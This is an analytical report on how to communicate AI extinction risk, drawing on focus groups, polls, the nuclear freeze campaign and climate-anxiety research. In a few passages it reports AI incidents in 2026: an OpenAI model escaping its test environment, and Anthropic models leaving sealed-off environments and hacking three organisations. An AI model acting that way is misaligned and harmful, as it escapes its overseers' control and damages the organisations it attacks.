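### Exponential growth and personal reference

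People also tend to underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI system can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and the length of task it can complete doubles every six months. After six months, it can complete two-hour tasks. Someone who expects it to gain another hour every six months would predict 11-hour tasks after five years. But after ten doublings, it could complete tasks that take a person 1,024 hours, or about half a year of full-time work.

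Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this bias makes scenarios of rapid AI progress feel unrealistic. The bias is well documented, even among educated people who know about it. It could explain why someone thinks dangerous AI is decades away, but not why they would reject a warning that makes no prediction about speed. Readers may also doubt that the doubling will continue, which is a disagreement about the facts. A writer can spare readers the mental arithmetic by saying what systems could do two years ago and what they can do now.

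The other proposed barrier is a lack of personal reference, since nobody has lived through an AI takeover, while almost everyone has had a job or been a teenager. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the self-reference effect, the tendency to remember information better after relating it to oneself. But a reader could remember a warning about jobs for months without doing anything about it, as the focus groups suggest.

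The fear-appeal results are a better reason to use personal language, and a warning about extinction can be as personal as one about jobs.

The 1983 television film *The Day After*, about nuclear war, is a possible counterexample because it affected public opinion even though no viewer had lived through such a war. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima, and that millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, people can take a catastrophe seriously without having experienced all of it, and a smaller event of the same kind may be enough.

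Trippenbach and colleagues call their use of psychology "inferential" and say they have no direct experiments on AI. They also cite polls in which most people consider an AI catastrophe unlikely, so simple disbelief may explain the ranking better. The two explanations lead to opposite advice. If people are avoiding thoughts of death, more vivid warnings should put them off, but if they just don't believe in the danger, they should respond to evidence.

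### Moving from nearer harms to catastrophe

The results of Engagious' focus groups in July and August 2026 are more consistent with disbelief, because quotations from company heads had not persuaded conservatives but the account of the escaped OpenAI model did. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, Anthropic then found that several of its own models had also left sealed-off environments, and that they had hacked three organisations.

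Engagious recommends a sequence of four steps:

1. Describe current problems, such as lost jobs, harm to children and the loss of privacy.
2. Use the OpenAI incident as an example of an emerging problem.
3. Describe future catastrophes, in which people misuse AI or AI itself threatens humanity.
4. Propose specific government safeguards.

The ranking survey asked respondents to rank jobs and extinction against each other, whereas in this sequence the speaker uses the nearer harms to gain some credibility before making the less familiar claim about extinction. Engagious also dropped the argument that AI makes people dumber, because users did not think it applied to them, and replaced it with the more successful argument that AI is dehumanising. Personal relevance can evidently work against a message when it sounds like an insult.

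Regardless of their fears about catastrophe, participants supported safeguards such as stronger export controls on AI chips, state safety laws if Congress did nothing, and more local control over data centres. Conservatives preferred such measures to "more regulation" in general, because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly, and one woman asked who was "regulating the regulators".

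Surveys show similar support for moderate rules. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% of American adults wanted companies to disclose safety test results, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system.

The focus groups can't show that the order matters. Every script began with current problems, so nobody heard the incident first or extinction alone. Engagious also doesn't report how many people took part.

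The incident may also have made the 2025 ranking outdated. In late 2026 MIRI wrote that the global conversation on AI "has begun", citing a resignation from Anthropic, calls for a slowdown and several incidents with rogue AI. Extinction messages might score better if the survey were repeated now.

### The case for candour

MIRI wants governments to stop development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) argues that ordinary political bargaining would turn a law meant to prevent extinction into "ineffective compromises". It argues that lawmakers would pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they understood that everyone would otherwise die. On this view, a campaign about jobs could win many votes and still fail, because lawmakers would settle for a law about jobs.

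MIRI's strategy gives three reasons for speaking bluntly. Many other organisations already use softer messages, so a candid one adds something missing. Audiences notice when someone is manipulating them. A demand as large as a worldwide halt makes sense to people only if they hear the full reason for it. MIRI accepts that some people may stop inviting its staff to meetings, but expects its reputation for honesty to be worth more in the long run.

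In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares illustrates the problem with SB 1047, a California bill that, by his account, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Legislators weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares who had helped write the bill thought it failed because it was slightly too controversial. Soares thought it was too mild to be believable, because people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for just an annual report. He concedes that the episode fits both explanations.

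His other evidence comes mostly from private conversations and from requests for endorsements of his book. Of about seven national security professionals approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one was too busy. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. National security professionals who are willing to read a book about extinction are also an unusual audience, so their reactions are weak evidence of how voters would respond.

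ControlAI, a campaign group, uses the same approach with legislators. According to its *2025 Impact report*, it briefed over 200 parliamentarians "without mincing words" in little more than a year, and more than 110 British lawmakers joined its coalition. This is good evidence that politicians will listen to such warnings and some will support them publicly. It doesn't show that a softer message would have done worse, because ControlAI had no comparison group.

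Trippenbach and colleagues warn that a campaign about nearer harms could lead only to weak laws, such as parental controls for chatbots or content warnings, which might satisfy the public and leave the larger danger untouched. They hope that some remedies will address both. For example, a law that responds to chatbot-related suicides could require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help with more dangerous systems.

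That argument works better for children than for jobs. Testing is an obvious remedy for a chatbot that harms teenagers. The obvious remedies for lost jobs are retraining and unemployment pay, which do nothing to keep a powerful AI system under control. A campaign about jobs would have to ask for slower AI development to get a law that also reduced the risk of extinction. The highest-scoring subject may therefore be the most likely to produce the narrow laws that MIRI fears.

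How much the choice of subject matters depends on which policy is necessary. If testing and audits would greatly reduce the risk of extinction, a campaigner can probably win support for them without mentioning that risk. If only a worldwide halt would work, the public has to accept a much larger sacrifice, which concern about chatbots is unlikely to justify. Johanna's experiment provides limited evidence for the second point, since the most frightening article raised support for a pause the most.

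People can be candid about extinction and still use nearer events to introduce it. In June 2026, MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* introduced a daily news channel that also covers jobs, privacy and robots, in the hope that newcomers will become more willing to consider the long-term danger. According to *Against Moloch 38*, Soares used the escape of OpenAI's models as an argument in the New York Times.

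They still differ on whether a campaigner may leave extinction out. Someone worried about both teenagers and extinction can honestly give a talk about teenagers. But if a listener asks what worries them most, an answer that omits extinction would be misleading, and the listener might reasonably distrust the rest of the talk after finding out. No experiment has measured how often this happens or how much support campaigners lose when it does.

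### One warning in three versions

Suppose a campaign wants people to support mandatory safety tests for AI. All three versions of its message below end with the same request: "Call your representative and ask them to back a law that makes AI companies pass independent safety tests before they release powerful systems. New medicines already have to pass such tests. The call takes about three minutes."

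| Version | Text before the request |
|---|---|
| Extinction only | AI companies are trying to build systems far more capable than people, and nobody knows how to control them. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two leading AI scientists, warn that this could cause human extinction. That would include you and everyone you love. |
| Near harm only | AI companies release chatbots that teenagers confide in, without fully understanding how they will behave. A 16-year-old in California died by suicide after confiding in one. Any family with a teenager and a phone could face the same danger. |
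| Near harm leading to extinction | AI companies release chatbots that teenagers confide in, without fully understanding how they will behave. This year, AI models escaped from a test environment and hacked other organisations. Leading AI scientists warn that more capable systems could cause human extinction. |

People would probably rank the extinction-only version last of the three. It should still raise the average reader's estimate of the risk slightly, as AI Impacts' short arguments did. Conservatives may discount the scientists as they discounted the company heads, although scientists have less obvious commercial motives. Support for testing has little room to rise because nearly nine in ten people already favour similar rules. If the campaign wanted a pause instead, there would be a better case for using this version than the near-harm version.

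People would probably rank the near-harm version highest, particularly women and older people, who responded most to messages about children in the 2025 survey. It might prompt more calls by making the issue feel urgent, but nobody has tested this. There is no reason to expect it to change what readers think about extinction. Some readers might also decide that an age limit for chatbots would make the broader law unnecessary.

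The combined version is the best first draft for a campaign that wants readers to support testing and understand the larger danger. The focus groups suggest that the incident would make extinction more believable to people who dismiss expert warnings. Mentioning extinction probably won't make readers forget the teenager, since Hoes and Gilardi found that catastrophe headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. The main risk is that a parent may feel the writer has used a child's death to introduce a different subject. A writer could reduce that risk by starting with a less painful harm, such as a chatbot giving teenagers dangerous advice.

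A small change to an experiment could test the dispute over narrow laws directly. After reading one version, each person would choose between two real petitions, one for parental controls on chatbots and one for independent tests of all powerful AI systems. If readers of the near-harm version mostly chose parental controls while readers of the combined version mostly chose testing, MIRI would be right to worry about leaving extinction out. If both groups chose testing equally often, campaigners would have less reason to think that a story about a teenager leads only to laws that protect teenagers.

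## Checking whether concern becomes political action

In September 2026, 73% of Americans told pollsters they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In October, voters asked about the midterm elections named the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as their top issues. Turning concern into a change in the law takes several steps, and a campaign can stall at any of them.

| Step | Evidence that a campaign has got this far | What a stall here looks like |
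|---|---|---|
| Belief | Most people accept the danger when asked | People dismiss the warning as far-fetched |
| Salience | People rank the issue near the top of their priorities | People say they are worried but vote on other things |
| Organised demand | People join groups, write letters and march | The issue is in the news, but legislators hear from few voters |
| A policy on offer | Politicians can vote yes or no on a specific proposal | Campaigners agree on the danger but ask for different things |
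| A decision | A government passes a law or signs a treaty | Leaders adopt the campaign's language without its policy |

Public concern doesn't have to come before political action. ControlAI briefs legislators directly, which could produce a decision before most voters care. A clear proposal can also help create public demand for it.

### Why people who feared nuclear war rarely acted

The threat of nuclear war is the best historical test, because psychologists studied the public's reaction to it for decades. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies, and *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1987) covered the same subject for psychologists.

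People in one Pittsburgh survey put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three on average, and about 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. Together, these answers imply roughly a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack, yet most people seldom worried about it. Although 77% supported a mutual freeze on American and Soviet weapons, most never wrote to a representative, gave money to a campaign group or signed a petition.

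Some psychologists attributed people's inaction on nuclear war to denial or numbness. Fiske's simpler explanation is that most people do little in politics beyond voting, and they didn't expect anything they did about nuclear war to make a difference. If they were right, she argues, their inaction was not irrational. She also warns that researchers who care deeply about nuclear war may assume that everyone else is secretly just as disturbed. *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War* (Fuld and Nevin, 1988) likewise traces inaction to a sense that individual action doesn't matter, and expects education about the danger to achieve little unless it changes that belief.

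Antinuclear activists held only slightly stronger views than everyone else. They differed mainly in how often they thought about nuclear war (several minutes a day) and in believing that citizens acting together could prevent it. However, joining a campaign would itself make someone think about nuclear war more often. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, also thought war was likely, but they believed it was survivable and could not be prevented. People with similar expectations thus acted very differently depending on what they thought would help.

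### What "The Day After" changed

ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, on 20 November 1983. About 100 million people watched it, according to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012). Because ABC had publicised the film heavily, researchers had time to survey people beforehand.

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran national telephone surveys before and after the broadcast of the film *The Day After* and tracked communications to the White House, Congress, ABC and antinuclear groups. The film did not transform people's views on defence or start a new movement. The one surprise was a rally-round-the-flag effect that helped President Reagan.

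Other studies found much the same. Fiske cites more than a dozen reports in which the film had no effect on policy preferences. Viewers did think about nuclear war more, but only for a few weeks. People who hadn't watched also thought about it more, so the publicity probably mattered at least as much as the film. Some people called antinuclear groups, mostly to ask for information.

Researchers disagree about whether *The Day After* made people feel more helpless. Fiske concludes that it had essentially no effect on people's sense of political efficacy. But Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and found that people felt less able to help prevent a war but were more likely to say they intended to try. This fits poorly with the theory that frightened people act only if they feel effective, although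 the survey measured intentions, and there was no surge of letters after the broadcast.

The film is a weaker test of fear's political effects than it first appears, because support for a freeze was already so high that it had little room to rise, and the film didn't propose any policy. It shows that a frightening broadcast seen by a large part of the country can fail to produce political action when it contains no call to act.

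The film may have had more influence on Reagan. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, links it to Reagan's later turn towards arms control, and quotes a diary entry in which Reagan called it "very effective" and said it left him "greatly depressed". But in the same entry, which Mental Floss quotes at greater length, Reagan wrote that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and prevent a nuclear war. He had also been saying publicly since April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won, so the film may have strengthened this view but can't have been its source.

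### What the Nuclear Freeze campaign added

The largest protests were over by the time the film was shown. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* traces the campaign behind those protests to a 1979 proposal by Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher. She told peace groups to ask both superpowers to halt their weapons programmes together, instead of asking the United States to halt alone. She predicted that the great majority of Americans would agree. Polls later supported her prediction, showing that the public favoured a mutual freeze but not a unilateral one.

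Forsberg and a colleague then wrote a plan for 1980 to 1984. The campaign would win over peace organisations first, then major interest groups, then the general public, and only then enter electoral politics. Without waiting for this sequence, supporters in western Massachusetts put a freeze measure on the ballot in November 1980, and it passed in 59 of 62 towns. Many of these voters were not on the left. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* notes that the measure passed in 30 of the 33 communities that Reagan won on the same day.

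By the end of 1982, nearly a million people had demonstrated in New York, and the campaign had collected more than 2.3 million signatures. Nine of the ten states that voted on freeze measures had passed them. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected one, and the two governments never negotiated a freeze.

The campaign did not need to change many minds. Support for a freeze averaged 72% in 1983, virtually the same as in 1982. In a Newsweek poll from early 1982, 60% already favoured a freeze, although 43% had not heard of the campaign. The organisers gave people ways to act on an opinion they already held, such as signing a petition or voting for a measure.

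Fear still mattered. Maar argues that the campaign grew so quickly because Reagan's arms build-up, and his officials' talk of fighting a nuclear war, alarmed people. By the end of Reagan's first year in office, more than half of those polled saw him as a nuclear risk-taker. But organisers also helped to spread the alarm. During Ground Zero Week in April 1982, a non-profit arranged talks, films and vigils about the effects of nuclear war in 650 communities. This makes it impossible to separate the effects of fear and organising cleanly. The safest reading is that fear was not enough by itself, because it was widespread for decades without producing a movement of this size. Equally good organising might also have failed in a calmer year.

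Historians disagree about what the campaign achieved. Wittner considers it a success, because Reagan softened his language within weeks of the freeze resolution's arrival in Congress, and large arms reductions followed after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. Others, whom Maar criticises, credit Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons. Maar thinks the campaign was influential but lost momentum, partly because politicians used its popularity to win elections while weakening the proposal. The White House also tried to absorb the movement. One aide advised that the administration would have to adopt "freeze language" to win over any significant part of it. In 1983 Reagan announced a missile defence programme, nicknamed Star Wars, which offered voters a different response to their fear of nuclear war.

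### American opinion on AI in autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". The newsletter *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that the post had 104 million views within a day. A view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), the story gained credibility when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

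Polls over the next few weeks found widespread concern. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

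These answers show belief and policy support, but they are poor measures of how much people think about the subject on their own, because the pollster raised it. Rethink Priorities, a research group, polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023 and estimated that 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI, yet 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives.

Polls that compared AI with other issues suggest that it remained a low priority in autumn 2026. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest in Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). An AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reports that inflation had been Americans' top issue for four years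 and that its importance reached a new high that October. AI may still have become more important to voters than it was in the summer. Checking that would require answers to the same question about priorities from just before and just after the resignation, and none of these polls provides both.

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Over a longer period, concern has grown among liberals but not conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The nuclear freeze campaign won in towns that voted for Reagan, and an AI campaign will find it harder to win similar support across parties if concern keeps growing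 only among liberals.

### Why timing doesn't show what caused the concern

The September polls came soon after Coxon's post, but other events in the same months may also have contributed to the high levels of concern. OpenAI's model had escaped from its test environment during the summer, and Quinnipiac introduced its own results by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents. The share of American workers who feared that technology would make their jobs obsolete had also risen by seven points in a year, to 27% (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Someone who fears for their job may give a gloomier answer to any question about AI.

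Earlier concern may also have caused some of the 104 million views, since a resignation letter probably spreads further when readers are already worried.

Comparing people who saw the post with people who did not would help only a little. Those who saw it probably follow AI news more closely, and the others would have heard about it from friends and newspapers, just as people who missed *The Day After* were affected by the publicity. A daily poll that had started weeks earlier would be better. If concern had been flat and then jumped on 9 September, the resignation would be a plausible cause, though the poll couldn't separate the effect of the post from that of the news coverage that followed.

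### From changed statements to decisions

Politicians began to talk about AI differently that autumn. On 14 September, the Associated Press reported that President Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On 4 October he announced a task force on the subject. Reuters reported that in early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. But Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

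On 30 November, Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement on human oversight, incident reports and independent checks. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September.

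Public concern may have contributed to both shifts, but so may the incidents themselves, advice from officials or rivalry with China. None of these statements is yet a binding limit on AI companies. Reagan told antinuclear protesters "I'm with you" in April 1982 while his staff were organising against the freeze, so campaigners have reason to judge a government by what it signs. A British agreement that specified checks and a date would be much better evidence of progress than a promise of human control.

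In the United States, the AI campaign seems to have stalled mainly at salience and organised demand. Its roughly 71,000 signatures for a prohibition and 1,000 pledges to march are far below the Freeze's 2.3 million signatures and nearly a million demonstrators. Both AI totals predate Coxon's resignation, and newer totals would show whether the publicity led anyone to sign or march.

Campaigners also lack a single proposal like the Freeze. Some want safety tests, and others want a slowdown or a worldwide halt. When Quinnipiac offered several options, 30% of people wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. A campaign for a halt still has to persuade most people that slowing down is not enough. A campaign for safety standards already has the public's agreement, so it should focus on getting supporters to contact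 legislators. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, has called for mandatory safeguards and testing, which supporters could ask their own legislators to support.

### People who expect the end in their lifetime

Average concern may hide a group that expects disaster soon and would accept far more drastic policies. *End of world beliefs are common* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026) studied such people in six pilot studies and a main survey, with 3,488 participants in total from the United States and Canada. About a third of the 1,409 Americans in the main survey said the world would end within their lifetime.

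Billet explains in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that by the end, some people mean extinction, some the collapse of civilisation, and others a transformation that could lead to a utopia, so the figure doesn't show that a third of Americans expect human extinction. The researchers also sought a religiously diverse sample, and nonreligious participants thought the end was less imminent than religious ones did, so a different mix of people could have given a different figure.

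Each participant answered questions about one of five kinds of risk, such as environmental or technological risk. People who thought the end was near saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action against them. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) gives the examples of spending a massive part of the national budget on the problem and imposing martial law. People who thought humans would cause the end also saw greater risk, and the university's summary links this belief to support for extreme action as well. People who thought a divine force would cause the end were less willing to support such measures.

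The results suggest that not everyone who expects the world to end soon will give up. Billet says in UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* that people who felt they had some personal control were more willing to accept dramatic government intervention.

The evidence is thinner for AI. Only about 280 people would have answered about technological risks, which included disinformation as well as AI. The survey was also observational, so it can't show that persuading someone the end is near would make them support stronger laws. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that the researchers tested the links with policy only in the United States.

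### Threats and violence

Billet and colleagues did not measure willingness to hurt someone, which is very different from supporting martial law in a survey. Critics of extinction warnings worry that a few frightened people will conclude that violence is justified. One case shows how hard it is to establish such a motive.

In November 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after an alleged threat from someone previously involved with the protest group Stop AI. Stop AI said this person had assaulted another member who refused to hand over access to the group's money, and had renounced non-violence. The group said it had expelled the person and warned the police, and that it remained committed to peaceful protest.

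On that account, fear of AI, a quarrel over money and the person's state of mind may each have contributed. An allegation is also weaker evidence than a court finding. Better evidence of motive would include what someone wrote before an attack, whether they had been violent over other matters, and why they chose the target.

Fear alone is a very poor predictor of violence. If 38% of American adults are very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, that is around 100 million people, and almost none of them have threatened anyone. A warning could still be one influence on a person who was already unstable, and survey experiments with a few thousand participants are far too small to detect such a rare effect.

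Campaign groups have practical as well as moral reasons to respond as Stop AI did. The Freeze's leaders worked hard to look respectable, but Reagan still claimed in 1982 that "foreign agents" had helped to start their campaign. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it. An attack by a supporter would give opponents a much stronger argument against a campaign than Reagan had.

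## Estimating the psychological cost to the public

Extinction warnings can cause worry, poor sleep or trouble at work. Climate research is the best source for estimating this cost because it covers many people who are distressed about climate change but have not lost a home to a flood or fire. Climate anxiety is correlated with depression and lower well-being, but it is much less clear how much of the distress comes from frightening messages.

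### How researchers measure climate anxiety

Researchers most often measure climate anxiety with the Climate Change Anxiety Scale, which Clayton and Karazsia published in 2020. People rate 13 statements from 1 ("never") to 5 ("almost always"). Gago, Sargisson and Milfont list them all in *A meta-analysis on the relationship between climate anxiety and wellbeing*. Eight are about thoughts and feelings, such as having nightmares about climate change, and five are about daily life, such as being less able to work or to have fun with friends.

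The average of the 13 answers mixes repetitive thinking with impairment. Suppose Ana answers "almost always" to three statements saying that she writes down her thoughts about climate change, wonders why she can't handle it better, and wonders why she reacts to it as she does. Ben answers "almost always" to having trouble concentrating, sleeping and finishing work. If both answer "never" to the other ten statements, each averages 1.9 out of 5, even though Ben probably needs help much more than Ana does.

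The scale also largely misses ordinary worry, because Clayton and Karazsia adapted its statements from questionnaires about clinical symptoms. Someone who expects the worst from climate change but sleeps and works well could score close to the minimum. Other researchers use "climate anxiety" more loosely. According to Dunne's *What is ‘climate anxiety’?* (2025), Kühner and colleagues count any anxiety or worry about climate change. A headline about widespread climate anxiety could therefore mean that many people are struggling to function or only that many are worried.

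No agreed score separates mild climate anxiety from severe. Rana, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the relationship of eco-emotions*, declined to label scores "low" or "high" for this reason. But they report that most studies using the Climate Change Anxiety Scale found average scores towards the bottom of its range.

In *Association between climate change awareness-related psychological distress and mental health*, Peuskens, Detraux and colleagues (2026) reviewed 67 studies that measured at least some impairment. They concluded that distress from knowing about climate change "rarely results in significant functional impairment", even among people at risk of mental illness.

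### The ten-country survey of young people

The results of a widely quoted survey are much more alarming. For *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government*, Hickman, Marks and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,000 people aged 16 to 25 in each of ten countries. Of the 10,000 respondents, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed", and more than 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives. Respondents learned the topic only after opening the survey, so worried people had no special reason to start it.

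The figure for daily life comes from a single yes-or-no question. According to Hickman, Marks and colleagues' *Poll Questions*, people were to answer yes if their feelings affected at least one of nine things, including eating, sleeping, school, relationships and having fun. A student who enjoyed a day at the beach less and one who had stopped attending school would both have answered yes.

The answers also varied in ways that worry doesn't explain:

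| Country | Very or extremely worried | Daily life negatively affected |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 84% | 74% |
| India | 68% | 74% |
| Nigeria | 51% | 66% |
| Portugal | 65% | 37% |
| France | 58% | 35% |
| United Kingdom | 49% | 28% |
| United States | 46% | 26% |

In Nigeria, more people reported harm to their daily lives than reported high worry, while in France the opposite was true. Some people may have been thinking of heat or floods when they answered, although the question was about feelings. Across all ten countries, worry and harm to daily life correlated at only 0.22, so they shared about 5% of their variance.

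People who felt more reassured by governments were slightly more likely to report harm to their daily lives (r = 0.21), the opposite of what one would expect. Differences between countries may explain this, since young people in India and the Philippines reported both the most reassurance and the most harm. Some people may also tend to answer yes to whatever a survey asks, a problem that Hickman and colleagues acknowledge.

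Hickman and colleagues did not measure mental health or the severity of anyone's anxiety, so their data can't show that such distress "will negatively affect" young people's mental health, as they claim. The survey is good evidence that many young people find climate change frightening, but not that nearly half of them have a serious problem.

McLean (2024), in *Do Climate Anxiety and Pro-Environmental Behaviour Affect One Another?*, gave the full anxiety scale to 700 Australian and New Zealand adults and found far less impairment, with very low scores throughout the sample. These adults came from richer countries, and many were older than Hickman's participants, so the two results don't contradict each other. But in estimates of the psychological harm from AI warnings, a loose question about "negative effects" will probably produce a much higher figure than a questionnaire about specific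 symptoms.

### Links with depression, anxiety and well-being

Three recent meta-analyses agree that people with more climate anxiety tend to feel worse in general. The largest is by Kühner and colleagues. According to Sika (2025), in *Study*, a press release from Leipzig University, they combined 94 studies of 170,747 people in 27 countries and found that climate anxiety went with lower well-being. Gago and colleagues included only studies that used the Climate Change Anxiety Scale, while Rana and colleagues looked at young adults:

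| Climate or eco-anxiety compared with | Average correlation | Likely range in a new study | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being (Gago and colleagues) | -0.296 | -0.54 to 0.11 | 25 |
| Depression (Rana and colleagues) | 0.29 | -0.06 to 0.57 | 21 |
| General anxiety (Rana and colleagues) | 0.34 | 0.06 to 0.57 | 33 |
| Stress (Rana and colleagues) | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.55 | 10 |

With a correlation of 0.34, of two randomly chosen young adults, the one with more climate anxiety would also have more general anxiety about 61% of the time. The ranges are wide because results varied between studies by much more than chance would explain.

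Similar wording in the questionnaires may account for some of these correlations. One statement on the climate scale is about finding it hard to have fun with family or friends because of climate concerns. A common depression questionnaire includes "I couldn't seem to get any enjoyment out of the things I did". Someone depressed for other reasons might agree with both. Gago and colleagues found that climate anxiety correlated more strongly with measures of symptoms than with measures of well-being such as life satisfaction, as one would expect if overlapping wording contributed to the correlations.

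The averages also hide people who worry a lot and are doing well. Gago and colleagues describe a 2005 study by Maria Ojala, who found two groups of very worried teenagers, one with low well-being and one with high. The second group felt more hope and anger, and especially a stronger sense of meaning. Ojala suggested that these feelings protect well-being, although teenagers who are already doing well may find it easier to feel hopeful.

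The psychological harm may be greatest for people who already have a mental health condition. Peuskens and colleagues cite an online survey in which people with a current diagnosis or treatment for such a condition had about three times the odds of high climate distress. They also describe a study of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, 28% of whom had obsessions or compulsions about climate change. Some repeatedly checked their pets' water bowls for fear that rising temperatures would evaporate the water. Climate change gave these patients something to fixate on, but it may not have caused their disorder, and some of them might otherwise have fixated on something else.

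Only three of the 67 studies in that review recruited psychiatric patients. A warning that doesn't harm the average reader could still leave a few vulnerable people much worse off, and the existing research would probably miss that harm.

### Does climate anxiety lead to action?

Campaigners might accept causing some distress if it gets people to act. *How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* (2026) combined 60 estimates from 20 studies and found an average correlation of 0.24 between eco-anxiety and environmentally friendly behaviour. The likely range for the correlation in a new study was -0.22 to 0.61, so in some groups more anxious people may do less.

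The correlation was higher for public action, such as activism and advocacy (0.36), than for private action, such as recycling or saving energy (0.22). This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that worry about AI will lead to political pressure, since people can do little about AI in private. But the gap is uncertain. In studies that adjusted for factors such as political views, the figure for private action rose to about 0.29. The paper also reports the unadjusted figure for private action as both 0.12 and 0.22.

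The researchers suggest that distress may "channel productively into systemic action". But activism may also make people anxious, and 53 of the 60 estimates came from surveys that questioned people only once, which makes it hard to tell whether the distress or the activism came first.

Part of the link may also come from how researchers score the questionnaire. Some add a set of statements about behaviour, such as "I recycle" and "I turn off lights", to the 13 anxiety statements. In *Climate anxiety, pro-environmental behavior, and perceived barriers in university students*, these added statements were the best predictors of students' environmental behaviour. It isn't surprising that people who say they recycle also report doing more for the environment. The statements about distress were much weaker predictors.

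British surveys suggest that people can act without being very anxious. *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action* distinguishes concern about climate change from anxiety about it. Concern was associated with private action and activism, and anxiety accounted for only part of that link.

McLean's study is a better test of cause and effect because she surveyed the same people once a month for five months. Her statistical model compared each person with their own usual level. She tested whether people who were more anxious than usual one month did more for the environment than usual the next, and whether people who did more one month were calmer the next. She found no evidence for either effect.

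Few participants in that study were very anxious, so it provides little evidence about severe anxiety, and its monthly surveys could have missed an effect that lasted only a few days. McLean also describes a smaller study by Pavani and colleagues with a contrary result. Among 167 French adults, those with more eco-anxiety reported more environmental behaviour a month later, even after the researchers accounted for their behaviour at the start. But because this study had only two surveys, it mostly compared anxious people with calmer people, who may differ in many other ways.

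Campaigners have little basis for treating lasting anxiety as a useful side effect of their warnings, or for promising worried supporters that joining a campaign will make them feel better.

### From correlations to harm caused by messages

A correlation between climate anxiety and depression would not be enough to show that alarming articles make people depressed, because at least three other explanations could produce it.

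Sika reports that people who often encounter information about climate change have more climate anxiety. Frequent exposure may make people anxious, but anxious people may also seek out bad news or notice it more. Dunne notes that the heavily exposed group includes climate scientists, journalists and teachers, who read about the subject for work. Anxious people's search for bad news therefore explains the link less completely, although people who care about the climate are probably more likely to choose those jobs.

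General anxiety may drive both measures. In *Psycho-social factors associated with climate distress, hope and behavioural intentions*, young people in Britain who worried more about the climate also worried more about other issues, which suggests that some people just worry more about everything. Rana's figures give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Climate anxiety correlated with general anxiety at 0.34. Suppose general anxiety and depression correlate at 0.7. General anxiety alone would then produce a correlation between climate anxiety and depression of

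$$0.34 \times 0.7 \approx 0.24$$

which is most of the 0.29 that Rana and colleagues found. Climate anxiety would not need to cause any depression at all.

Kühner and colleagues found that climate anxiety is distinct from general anxiety. Its links with age, sex and environmental action remained after they accounted for general anxiety. But climate anxiety could still do little to cause depression.

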